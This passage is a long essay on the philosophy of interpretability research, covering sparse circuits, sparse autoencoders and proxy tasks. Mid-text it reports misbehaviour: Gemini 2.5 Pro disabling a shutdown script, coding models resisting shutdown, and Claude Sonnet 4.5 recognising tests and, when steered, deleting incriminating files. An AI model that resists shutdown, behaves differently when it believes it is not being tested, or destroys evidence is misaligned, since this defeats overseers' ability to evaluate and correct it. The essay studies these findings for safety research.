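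The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could do the task with all other nodes frozen at their average activation over the training data. Nodes are very small parts of the model, such as single neurons. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, the model did very badly.

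The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average, so that the model closes one bracket where it needs two, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause the opposite mistake. Both attacks worked. This is much better evidence for the explanation than a high ablation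 score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict the failures. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which may compute an average too or may share the weakness for some other reason.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models containing these circuits take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the team has struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They suggest training a sparse counterpart to an existing model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

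The circuits also do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. If an explanation treats a part as irrelevant, performance should not change when researchers give that part any value it takes on other inputs, not just its average. Performance also should not change when they swap two values that the explanation treats as equivalent.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the same search method to look for a circuit that could not be there. The circuit had to continue phrases like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No story would teach a model this rule, but the search still found about 30 nodes that followed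 it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

The number of possible circuits makes this less surprising. A model with only 1,000 nodes has about 2 × 10⁵⁷ sets of 30, and a search that silences the other nodes can find a set whose effects happen to combine in the required way. Van Fraassen's Darwinian reply to Putnam fits this case very well: the circuit succeeds because the search discarded those that failed.

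Sensible tasks gave misleading circuits too. In one, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. Some nodes also played a role in the circuit that they did not play in the full model.

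Drori's results defeat any no-miracles argument that relies only on ablation scores, but not Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, which also requires the explanation to match the activations at each layer. Drori exposed the bad circuits by checking for that match and by trying sentences that the search had not used. A commenter on the post proposed also having a second algorithm try to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to ablate. The realist's argument is therefore reasonable when an explanation makes new predictions and gets the intermediate steps right, but weak when researchers offer as evidence the same score that a search optimised.

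Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Some separate evidence suggests that it is. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights across ordinary text instead of circuits for chosen tasks. They ablated a weight, found the predictions that changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers little. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 10% in another had a rule that kept working on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Even in the sparse models, most weights remain unexplained, and a rule for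 when a weight matters doesn't reveal what the weight does.

Setting weights to zero does not seem to be enough on its own to simplify a model's circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from an already trained image model made its circuits slightly larger. OpenAI's models may have simpler circuits because their nonzero weights are limited during training.

### If you can spray them

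Another argument for realism is based on what researchers can do with an entity, and it doesn't require any theory of that entity to be true. The philosopher Ian Hacking described an experiment that looked for fractions of an electron's charge on a metal ball. The experimenters adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". In his view, using electrons as tools to investigate something else commits a person to their existence, while only experimenting on them does not. A person can be sure that electrons exist and still doubt much of what physicists say about them.

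Steering a model with a deception feature resembles spraying electrons, which Hacking took as evidence that electrons are real. The feature's direction exists, since any list of numbers of the right length defines one, but the dispute is over whether the network uses it, and for what. Steering doesn't settle this, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model does. Harding's criteria come closer, because they include testing whether the network's performance suffers when researchers remove the information the direction carries.

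Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to Hacking's. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for quotation mark type from double to single. They then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a smaller effect. The researchers used a part they understood in one network as a tool for changing another. The result shows that the dense model responds to the translated signal. It is weaker evidence that the dense model normally relies on such a signal, partly because the researchers had trained the sparse model and the bridges to make the two models correspond.

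Hacking's argument therefore supports only a modest realism about networks, the view that a direction can be a real cause of a behaviour even if researchers have mislabelled the direction.

### Does debugging need the real cause?

Some researchers want to understand neural networks completely, a goal often called "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". They have kept to it while others, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, have turned to more immediate practical aims. They want the equivalent of a debugger, which pauses a program and shows its state. Programmers sometimes look for a bug by printing a few values as the program runs, but this can take many attempts and give a misleading picture. A debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

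Realists argue that a model's behaviour is often not enough to distinguish between hypotheses that matter, such as whether the model is honest or only behaves well during tests. If developers suppress a fault without knowing its cause, they don't know when it might come back. Future models may be very different from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

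This is a good argument for finding causes, but finding a real cause may not be enough to fix the fault. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports on circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts. On average, the circuits alone gave the expected word about the same probability as the full model. Ablating the circuit typically cut that probability to about an eighth. But for some prompts much of the probability remained, which suggests that other routes through the network supported the same word. A developer who removed one of those circuits would have removed a real cause of the behaviour without stopping it.

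Critics of the ambitious programme generalise this point. They argue that to be certain of any answer about a network, a researcher has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. That requires nearly complete knowledge of the network, which is more detail than a person can hold in mind. Defenders of the programme can point to progress. The indirect-object circuit of 2022 contained 26 whole attention heads, whereas the newer bracket-counting circuit has 7 nodes. The comparison favours the newer work because OpenAI trained its models to be easy to interpret, but it still suggests that people can understand more of a network than it seemed.

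### Units that researchers have abandoned

The history of science gives a reason to distrust realism. The philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day but whose central entities turned out not to exist, such as the ether that physicists once thought carried light. The same could be true of today's theories.

Interpretability researchers moved from studying single neurons to directions in activation space, and then to dictionary features, the entries in the lists that sparse autoencoders learn. Some now divide up the weights instead of the activations, a method called parameter decomposition. Someone who took each unit in turn to be what networks are made of would have changed their mind several times in a few years.

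Researchers have even returned to an older unit, the neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, the layers between its attention heads, give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Dictionary features also depend partly on the size of the dictionary and the random starting point of training. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from such features may reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction as well as the network's mechanism. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise a similar worry about parameter decomposition.

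The realist can reply that each change of unit kept most of what came before. A neuron is a direction along a single axis, and dictionary features are directions too, so the later units include the earlier ones or refine them. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 still detected curves after researchers came to doubt single neurons as a general unit. The network builds lines from edges and curves from lines, whichever unit a researcher uses to describe it.

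This is a good reply for the moves from neurons to directions to dictionary features. It is less convincing for parameter decomposition, because a component of the weights is not a pattern of activations, and someone would have to show that this method divides a computation into the same steps as the activation-based methods. A realist who relies on this reply also concedes part of the original position. *Zoom In* claimed that features are the fundamental units of networks, but the order of the steps has held up better than any choice of unit, so the realist should be more confident about how the steps fit together than about what the parts are.

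## The empiricist and pragmatic positions: predict, control and claim no more

Researchers who doubt that they can identify a network's real parts can still hold explanations to a demanding standard. Empiricists want an explanation to be right about all the phenomena in its scope, while pragmatists want it to work for a chosen purpose and accept mistakes that don't affect that purpose. People often conflate the two views because neither requires an explanation to describe the true mechanism.

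Pragmatists and empiricists disagree when the most useful explanation has known errors. Suppose a farm uses a neural network to sort abalone, a kind of shellfish, by age. Three simple rules that fit on a card reproduce 98% of the network's answers, while a list of 60 rules reproduces all of them. The card is more useful to staff who only need to notice when the network has gone badly wrong, so a pragmatist would call it the better explanation for them. An empiricist could hand out the card too, but could not accept it as a theory of the network, because it gets the network's answer wrong for 2% of the shellfish. Van Fraassen treats usefulness as a reason to prefer one empirically adequate theory to another, but not as a substitute for adequacy.

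### A theory that must fit every observation

The framework that Müller and colleagues built on constructive empiricism starts from a practical complaint. Developers, customers and auditors all ask questions about the same network, but each uses a different tool, and the answers can contradict each other. Müller and colleagues would rather keep one record that everybody consults, which they call a scientific theory of a black box. It has five parts:

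- an observation base, which stores everything recorded about the network;
- a hypothesis class, which fixes the form an explanation may take, such as a set of if-then rules;
- algorithms for building an explanation of that form and for revising it;
- the current explanation, which must agree with every stored observation;
- documentation detailed enough for an outsider to check and maintain the rest.

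Müller and colleagues give users grounds for both parts of acceptance in van Fraassen's sense, the belief and the commitment. Anyone can check the rules against the stored observations and follow a published procedure to repair the rules if the two conflict. The theory covers one fixed network, so developers who retrain the network need a new theory.

The demonstration uses a small network with four hidden layers that takes seven measurements of an abalone and assigns it to one of three classes. For each abalone, Müller and colleagues recorded the measurements, the network's answer, and scores from LIME, which estimate how much each measurement contributed to the answer. Their algorithm takes the measurements with the highest scores, at most three, and draws a "box" around abalone that got the same answer. A box is a rule that gives a range for each chosen measurement and the answer the network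 returns within those ranges. The network is right only 64% of the time, and the rules must reproduce its mistakes as well, because they are meant to explain the network rather than the abalone.

New observations can force three kinds of revision. If LIME picks a new combination of measurements, the algorithm creates a new box. If a shellfish falls outside every existing box, the algorithm stretches one that has the right answer, or adds a new box if stretching would cause a conflict. If a shellfish falls inside a box with the wrong answer, the algorithm dissolves the box and redistributes its contents. Two shellfish might also match on all the chosen measurements and still get different answers. No box could separate them, so the algorithm would allow a fourth measurement and rebuild everything. The rules would become harder to read, but Müller and colleagues put adequacy ahead of readability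 whenever the two conflict.

After 4,177 shellfish, 187 of which triggered a revision, the theory had just 20 boxes spread over 16 combinations of measurements. It is very compact, but a user can't use it to predict the network's answer for a new shellfish without first running the network. To find out which boxes apply, the user needs the shellfish's LIME scores, and computing them requires the network's answer and its responses to 5,000 altered copies of the input. The rules therefore organise only what the network has already done. At least 12 of the 16 combinations have a single box, which means that the network gave the same answer to every shellfish in each of those groups. Much of the sorting may have happened when LIME chose the measurements, after the network had already answered.

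An empiricist has good reason to include the LIME scores. Many different sets of rules can match the same outputs, and recording more about the network eliminates some of them. The remaining rules must fit more data, but they still don't have to match the network's real reasoning.

### Pragmatism with objective answers

Méloux and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism, because it tries to discover the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. They side with the pragmatists instead, and treat explanations as models useful for prediction, manipulation and control. In support they cite both van Fraassen, an empiricist, and pragmatists such as John Dewey, an example of how easily empiricism and pragmatism merge.

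They hold that once the task is fixed, which explanation is best is an objective matter, so their pragmatism does not allow just any explanation. They also want researchers to report how uncertain they are about an explanation, as medical researchers do for a drug's effect in a clinical trial.

One experiment by Méloux and colleagues shows why success on a task can mislead. They replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe on the activations could still predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. The probe could be used to sort reviews, though probably poorly, but it can't show what BERT learned about sentiment, because this network never learned anything. Méloux and colleagues suggest running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and counting only results that go beyond what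 those copies produce, a test they regard as a very low bar.

### Proxy tasks

The best-known pragmatists in the field are mostly concerned with which research to do, not with what an explanation is. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now works directly on problems it thinks people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across the board) to go well, and it measures progress on proxy tasks.

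A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt on current models and that stands in for a goal they can't yet test. If the goal is to stop future models from noticing that they are being tested, a proxy task might be to stop a current model from noticing. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make researchers more confident about reaching the goal. A set of conversations in which the model openly writes that it should lie would be a bad proxy for catching strategic deception, because a detector could get a perfect score on them and still miss every model that hides its intent to lie.

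In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, gave two reasons for proxy tasks. The first is that researchers fool themselves very easily, so they need objective tests of whether their insights are true. The second is that they also need to know whether the insights are useful, so the tests should relate to a goal that matters. The first reason is close to realism, because it treats success on a task as evidence that an explanation is right, much as Putnam treats the success of science as evidence for its theories. The team doesn't deny that networks have real mechanisms or that more ambitious work could succeed, but it expects to make more progress with other work. A realist could therefore adopt the whole programme without changing any philosophical view.

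The programme does give up completeness. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps. An explanation with gaps that large is not empirically adequate, but researchers might still catch a dangerous model with it.

### A year on sparse autoencoders

The team argues partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it first judged by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how much an improvement mattered. A perfect score would have been very valuable but seemed unattainable. Nanda reports learning little in the first half of that year.

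This is a difficulty for empiricists too. Accuracy in rewriting activations measures how well an explanation fits the phenomena, and until the fit is perfect, someone has to decide which errors matter. Müller and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a perfect fit, which is feasible with seven measurements and three possible answers. Nobody has come close to a perfect fit for the activations of a large language model.

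The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They were good for finding things that researchers had not thought to look for, such as models' internal representations of whether they know facts about a given person or thing. But simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team had also expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. It concluded that autoencoders were useful but deserved less of the field's effort.

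It also concluded that researchers should try the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of maths problems on a computer. A message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, and the model could prevent this by disabling a script. It sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which could look like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time.

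The researchers didn't examine any activations, and didn't need to for their purpose. Their explanation was also more than a convenient fiction, because it predicted the effect of changing the instructions. It may not extend far beyond Gemini, though, since another group later found that some coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

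The team's lead example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for "evaluation awareness" from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In Google DeepMind's account, interpretability researchers at least partly repaired a crucial safety test that had stopped working. Nanda stresses that the method was crude, because the vector was just the difference between the activations for a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user.

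The story is broadly right, but the details in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* are more complicated. The researchers steered against 14 vectors, one at a time, on several sets of scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. Four of the vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts, and the other ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

| Scenarios | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, steered against test awareness | Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model |
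|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated temptations (100 prompts) | 0% | 0–5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The 8% figure therefore comes from the most effective vectors on one set of scenarios. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effects possible without making the model incoherent. As a control, they steered against ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features and saw no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that disruption alone did not cause the effect.

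But it doesn't estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside tests. To do that, the steering would have to remove the model's awareness of being tested and change nothing else. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the vectors also carried information about ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would have directly made the model less ethical. Google DeepMind's team mentions a similar worry but thinks it an unlikely explanation. The contrasting prompts contain nothing about good or bad behaviour, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

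In one scenario, the model worked for a company and could delete files that would incriminate it. It refused emphatically without steering, but when steered it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without the written deliberation that usually accompanies misbehaviour in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without thinking about the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. In either case, steering did more than give the ordinary model a false belief about its situation.

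Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the autoencoder features were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing misaligned responses from others in which the model did not mention being tested. Anthropic concluded that the features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour and that it does not yet understand the mechanism. Its best guess, a fairly benign one, is that noticing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles.

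The steering experiment works as a warning even though the mechanism is unknown. It showed that a score of 0% could depend partly on the model recognising the test, so nobody should take the score at face value. Using the experiment as a measurement requires an assumption about the mechanism, because the meaning of the 8% depends on what the steering removed. An empiricist would rather avoid that assumption by building scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real use and counting how often it misbehaves. Anthropic also calls for more realistic tests, but they are becoming harder to build. In its later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest.

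The experiment is also a weaker argument against sparse autoencoders than Nanda's account suggests. The autoencoders did not clearly steer better than the contrasting prompts, but Anthropic used one to discover that features for fake and fictional content had become more active on these tests as training progressed. When the researchers repeated the steering in longer simulated conversations, a vector from a pair of prompts and the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content both stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour.

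### Would Newton have passed the test?

Some critics think that asking researchers how their work will be useful keeps them from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and they would have done worse work had they considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. On this view, understanding intelligence is a similar problem, and a field that looks for modest improvements will never solve it.

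Google DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true, and says that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its own members disagree about how many. But it thinks that interpretability already attracts too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy that work most. It recommends exploring freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task on which the findings make a difference. The task doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Others reply to the critics that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that people can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

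Two weeks does seem short for anything like a new theory, even if researchers can extend it. But the examples support realism less than they might appear to. Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, as the orbit of Mercury showed. It was so valuable because it was accurate about a huge range of things, including many that Newton never considered. This is a reason to look for explanations that apply widely instead of tools for one task, and an empiricist could accept that reason as readily as a realist.

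### Does the metric displace understanding?

Another criticism, from 2026, is that pragmatic interpretability is a trap. Researchers take on the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they compete with people who only change a prompt or retrain the model. Projects survive if they improve a metric, and after a while nobody asks separately whether they taught us anything about the model. The critic advises researchers to commit either to understanding the network or to improving the metric, because work that attempts both will usually do neither well.

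The critic's example is a type of tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Users can't trace a description back to a particular part of the activations, and the describing model may report thoughts that the activations don't contain. Such a tool might improve a monitoring score while misleading everyone who reads its descriptions.

Pragmatists reply that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Even a simple prediction, such as the effect of ablating a certain part, can serve as a proxy task. The autoencoders support this reply. They did worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts, but they stayed in use for research because the team also valued discovery and had ways to test for it.

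Still, good tests of understanding are hard to design. The researchers who searched for the hidden goal had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, and Google DeepMind's team admits that some of the successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated search for them. Counting how often a model misbehaves is much easier. If researchers mostly use the easy tests, the critic's prediction could come true without anyone intending it. The advice to choose one aim seems too strong, though. Anthropic's steering experiment improved a safety test and also produced several findings about what changed inside the model during training. It helped that the researchers reported the scenarios where steering did nothing and said they could not explain the effect.

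### The shift in 2026

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms. Over the previous year, it moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that AI systems have begun to cause real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

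Lindsey raises another complication for the advice to start with the simplest method. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown. If that method becomes less reliable, pragmatists will have to study activations more often, for entirely practical reasons.

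Some researchers have become more optimistic about the ambitious programme. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The early image model InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but with ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to falls far short of knowing how they all work together. But pragmatists object to reverse-engineering because of the effort it takes, so if understanding the parts of a network becomes easy, they should want to do more of it.

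## The middle position: knowledge of structure

Interpretability researchers have changed their minds about the parts of a network more often than about how the steps of its computation fit together. Structural realists believe that science in general has a similar history. They hold that we can know how things are related even when we are wrong or undecided about what the things are. This puts them between the realist, who wants to identify the parts, and the empiricist, who wants only to account for the phenomena.

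### Fresnel's equations and the ether

The philosopher John Worrall, who revived the view in 1989, argued for it from the history of optics. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel described light as a vibration in the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a wave in the electromagnetic field. Fresnel's solid does not exist, but his equations for, say, how much light a pane of glass reflects also follow from Maxwell's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall's conclusion that the continuity between the two theories "is one of form or structure, not of content".

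Worrall could therefore accept both Putnam's argument from the success of science and Laudan's list of successful theories about things that don't exist. Fresnel's success was no miracle, because he was right about how certain quantities depend on one another. He was wrong about what those quantities belong to, but structural realism doesn't require belief in that part of a theory.

Worrall found the idea in Henri Poincaré, who wrote in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that science aims to know "the relations between things", and that no reality outside those relations is knowable. Chemistry offers another case. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, whereas Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen. Phlogiston does not exist, but both theories treat burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to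 powder) as one kind of process and smelting ore as its reverse.

Some structural realists think that things have natures we can't know, and others think that only structure exists. The first, more cautious view is enough for neural networks. A researcher can believe that a network's steps depend on one another in a certain way and leave open whether neurons, directions or something else carry them out.

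### Latent variables as coordinates

Joshi and colleagues apply this view to interpretability, drawing on causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden factors behind a set of data. They point out that the field's theorems only ever identify an equivalence class, a set of representations that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence. People in the field nonetheless often talk as though the world had one true list of factors.

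On this reading, researchers know only what all members of the class have in common. The latent variables in any one member, such as the entries in an autoencoder's code, are only coordinates. Two people can correctly describe the same point on a map with different numbers, one using its distances east and north of a church and the other using its distance and direction from the church.

Which representations fall into the same class depends on what researchers are able to do. Joshi and colleagues call the available interactions "affordances", a term from the psychologist James Gibson. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but anyone with a magnet can. Similarly, the two algorithms for XOR look identical to someone who can only choose inputs and read outputs, but researchers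 can distinguish them with an interchange intervention.

Joshi and colleagues think that research on identifiability already fits structural realism better than it fits the search for one true list. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) seems to find the opposite. None of the five machine-learning papers it covers took a structural realist position, and three treated representations as useful constructions. But one person classified all five, and most of them are about explainability in general, so the result is weak evidence about the views of people who study circuits or identifiability.

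### Why reconstruction cannot choose the axes

An autoencoder turns activations into a code and then rebuilds the activations from it. Suppose an audio model has three activations, and an autoencoder gives each recording a code of two numbers. The first number is 5 if the recording contains speech and 0 if not, and the second is 5 if it contains music and 0 if not. The third activation is always 1, but the autoencoder always rebuilds it as 0, so it makes a small error.

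We can make a second autoencoder by rotating the code. Where the first encodes an input as (*s*, *m*), the second encodes it as (0.8*s* + 0.6*m*, −0.6*s* + 0.8*m*). Its decoder undoes the rotation and then applies the first decoder.

| Recording | Activations | First code | Rotated code | Rebuilt by either | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | (5, 0, 1) | (5, 0) | (4, −3) | (5, 0, 0) | 1 |
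| Music | (0, 5, 1) | (0, 5) | (3, 4) | (0, 5, 0) | 1 |
| Both | (5, 5, 1) | (5, 5) | (7, 1) | (5, 5, 0) | 1 |

The errors are the same for any recording. If *r* is the first encoder, *q* its decoder and *t* the rotation, the second autoencoder computes

*q*(*t*⁻¹(*t*(*r*(*x*)))) = *q*(*r*(*x*)).

*t* doesn't have to be a rotation. Joshi and colleagues note that any invertible change of coordinates, even a nonlinear one, leaves the error unchanged.

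The first number stands for speech in the first code, but in the rotated code it is 4 for speech, 3 for music and 7 for both. Since the two autoencoders reconstruct equally well, a low error is no reason to say that one number represents speech. As far as reconstruction goes, the order, sign and scale of the numbers are arbitrary, and so is the way they divide speech from music. A researcher can safely report that both codes distinguish the three kinds of recording and lose the third activation.

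Training a sparse autoencoder also penalises active entries, often by the sum of the absolute values in the code. This breaks the tie, but not always in favour of the readable code. The penalties for the three recordings are 5, 5 and 10 in the first code, and 7, 7 and 8 in the rotated one. If all three kinds are equally common, the first code has the lower total. If more than half of the recordings contain both speech and music, the rotated code has the lower total, even though the audio model is the same. Joshi and colleagues accept that sparsity is a useful assumption but stress that it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

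They recommend adding more varied data or further assumptions until the remaining differences are harmless. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If its assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

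### Some tasks need finer knowledge than others

How much ambiguity is harmless depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum for each of three.

| Task | What the evidence must fix | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | The code up to an affine change, such as a rotation, stretch or shift | How the entries mix concepts |
| Steering | Which block of entries belongs to the concept | How the entries within that block mix |
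| Editing knowledge | Each individual entry | Order and scale |

In the audio example, a speech detector for the first code can check whether *s* is above 2.5. If the numbers in the rotated code are *u* and *v*, the rule 0.8*u* − 0.6*v* > 2.5 picks out the same recordings. A detector trained on either code could find a rule that works, so the rotation doesn't matter.

Steering depends more on which code is used. Adding 5 to the first number adds only speech in the first code, but it adds 4 units of speech and 3 of music in the rotated code. A researcher could correct for this by changing the right combination of numbers, but a low reconstruction error doesn't show which combination that is. Mixing would be harmless only among numbers that all represented speech. Knowledge editing is harder still, because changing one fact without changing related facts requires finding the individual entry.

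The table is a proposal that researchers still have to test. Joshi and colleagues leave open which equivalence classes are enough in practice for reliable steering or editing. But the idea already explains how a probe can detect a concept very well while steering with the same direction has side effects.

### Two patterns in the same data

A structural realist allows several accounts to be right because they share a structure. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, is more permissive. He calls a pattern in data real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element. One of his pictures has 900 dots that form five black bars, with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but the description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer, as long as the exceptions are rare.

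Dennett's main example resembles a neural network in that nothing about it is hidden. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid is on or off. If exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, it will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. With any other number, it goes off. Some groups of cells glide across the grid, and a large enough arrangement of them could work as a computer that plays chess. A person who recognised the chess program could guess its next move in their head, whereas predicting it from the rule would mean tracking trillions of cells. The program is a real pattern, even though the rule is stated only in terms of cells.

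Two people may find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who both get rich betting on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails, and Brown uses a complicated one that fails 5% of the time. They sometimes make different predictions, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett still sees no basis for saying that only one of the patterns is real. He accepts that they might disagree about something as grave as whether a person will commit suicide.

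This tolerance is hard to accept if two accounts disagree about when a model will write insecure code. Running the model on a given prompt would show which account predicted its behavior correctly, but Dennett would deny that one correct prediction shows which pattern is the real one.

Researchers may also need several accounts because they have several aims. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that false assumptions often help people understand a phenomenon by leaving out causes that don't matter for the question at hand. Different questions call for different simplifications, so Potochnik expects scientists to keep using many representations of the same phenomenon. The understanding they gain departs somewhat from the truth but still leads to scientific knowledge.

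Williams and colleagues bring a similar pluralism to interpretability. They see no reason to expect "One True Decomposition" of a network, just as biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on the researcher's settings. This dependence is a defect, as people usually regard it, only if there is a single correct list of features to find. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

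Pluralism is easiest to defend when the accounts answer different questions. For example, an account of a network's attention heads and an account of its neurons can both be true. But pluralism does not justify an account that answers its own question wrongly, such as one that attributes algorithm A for XOR to a network that implements algorithm B.

### Is anything left for the realist to assert?

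Suppose an account correctly predicts the result of every possible intervention at some level of detail. The structural realist regards any remaining difference between it and its rivals as a choice of coordinates. But an empiricist also believes the account is right about all those interventions, so it is hard to see what more the realist believes.

One answer is that van Fraassen's empiricist believes slightly less than a structural realist does, because his standard doesn't cover interventions that nobody performs. Many structural realists think that science also describes what *would* happen if someone performed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Giere suggested that constructive empiricism becomes a form of structural realism once we add realism about possibilities. An empiricist who thinks that arithmetic settles what unperformed interventions on a network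 would do is already close to structural realism.

The realist might also point out that two accounts could agree about every swap between whole attention heads but disagree about single neurons inside them. This difference is real, but a researcher could discover it by intervening on the neurons, and the empiricist can then ask the same question at the level of neurons.

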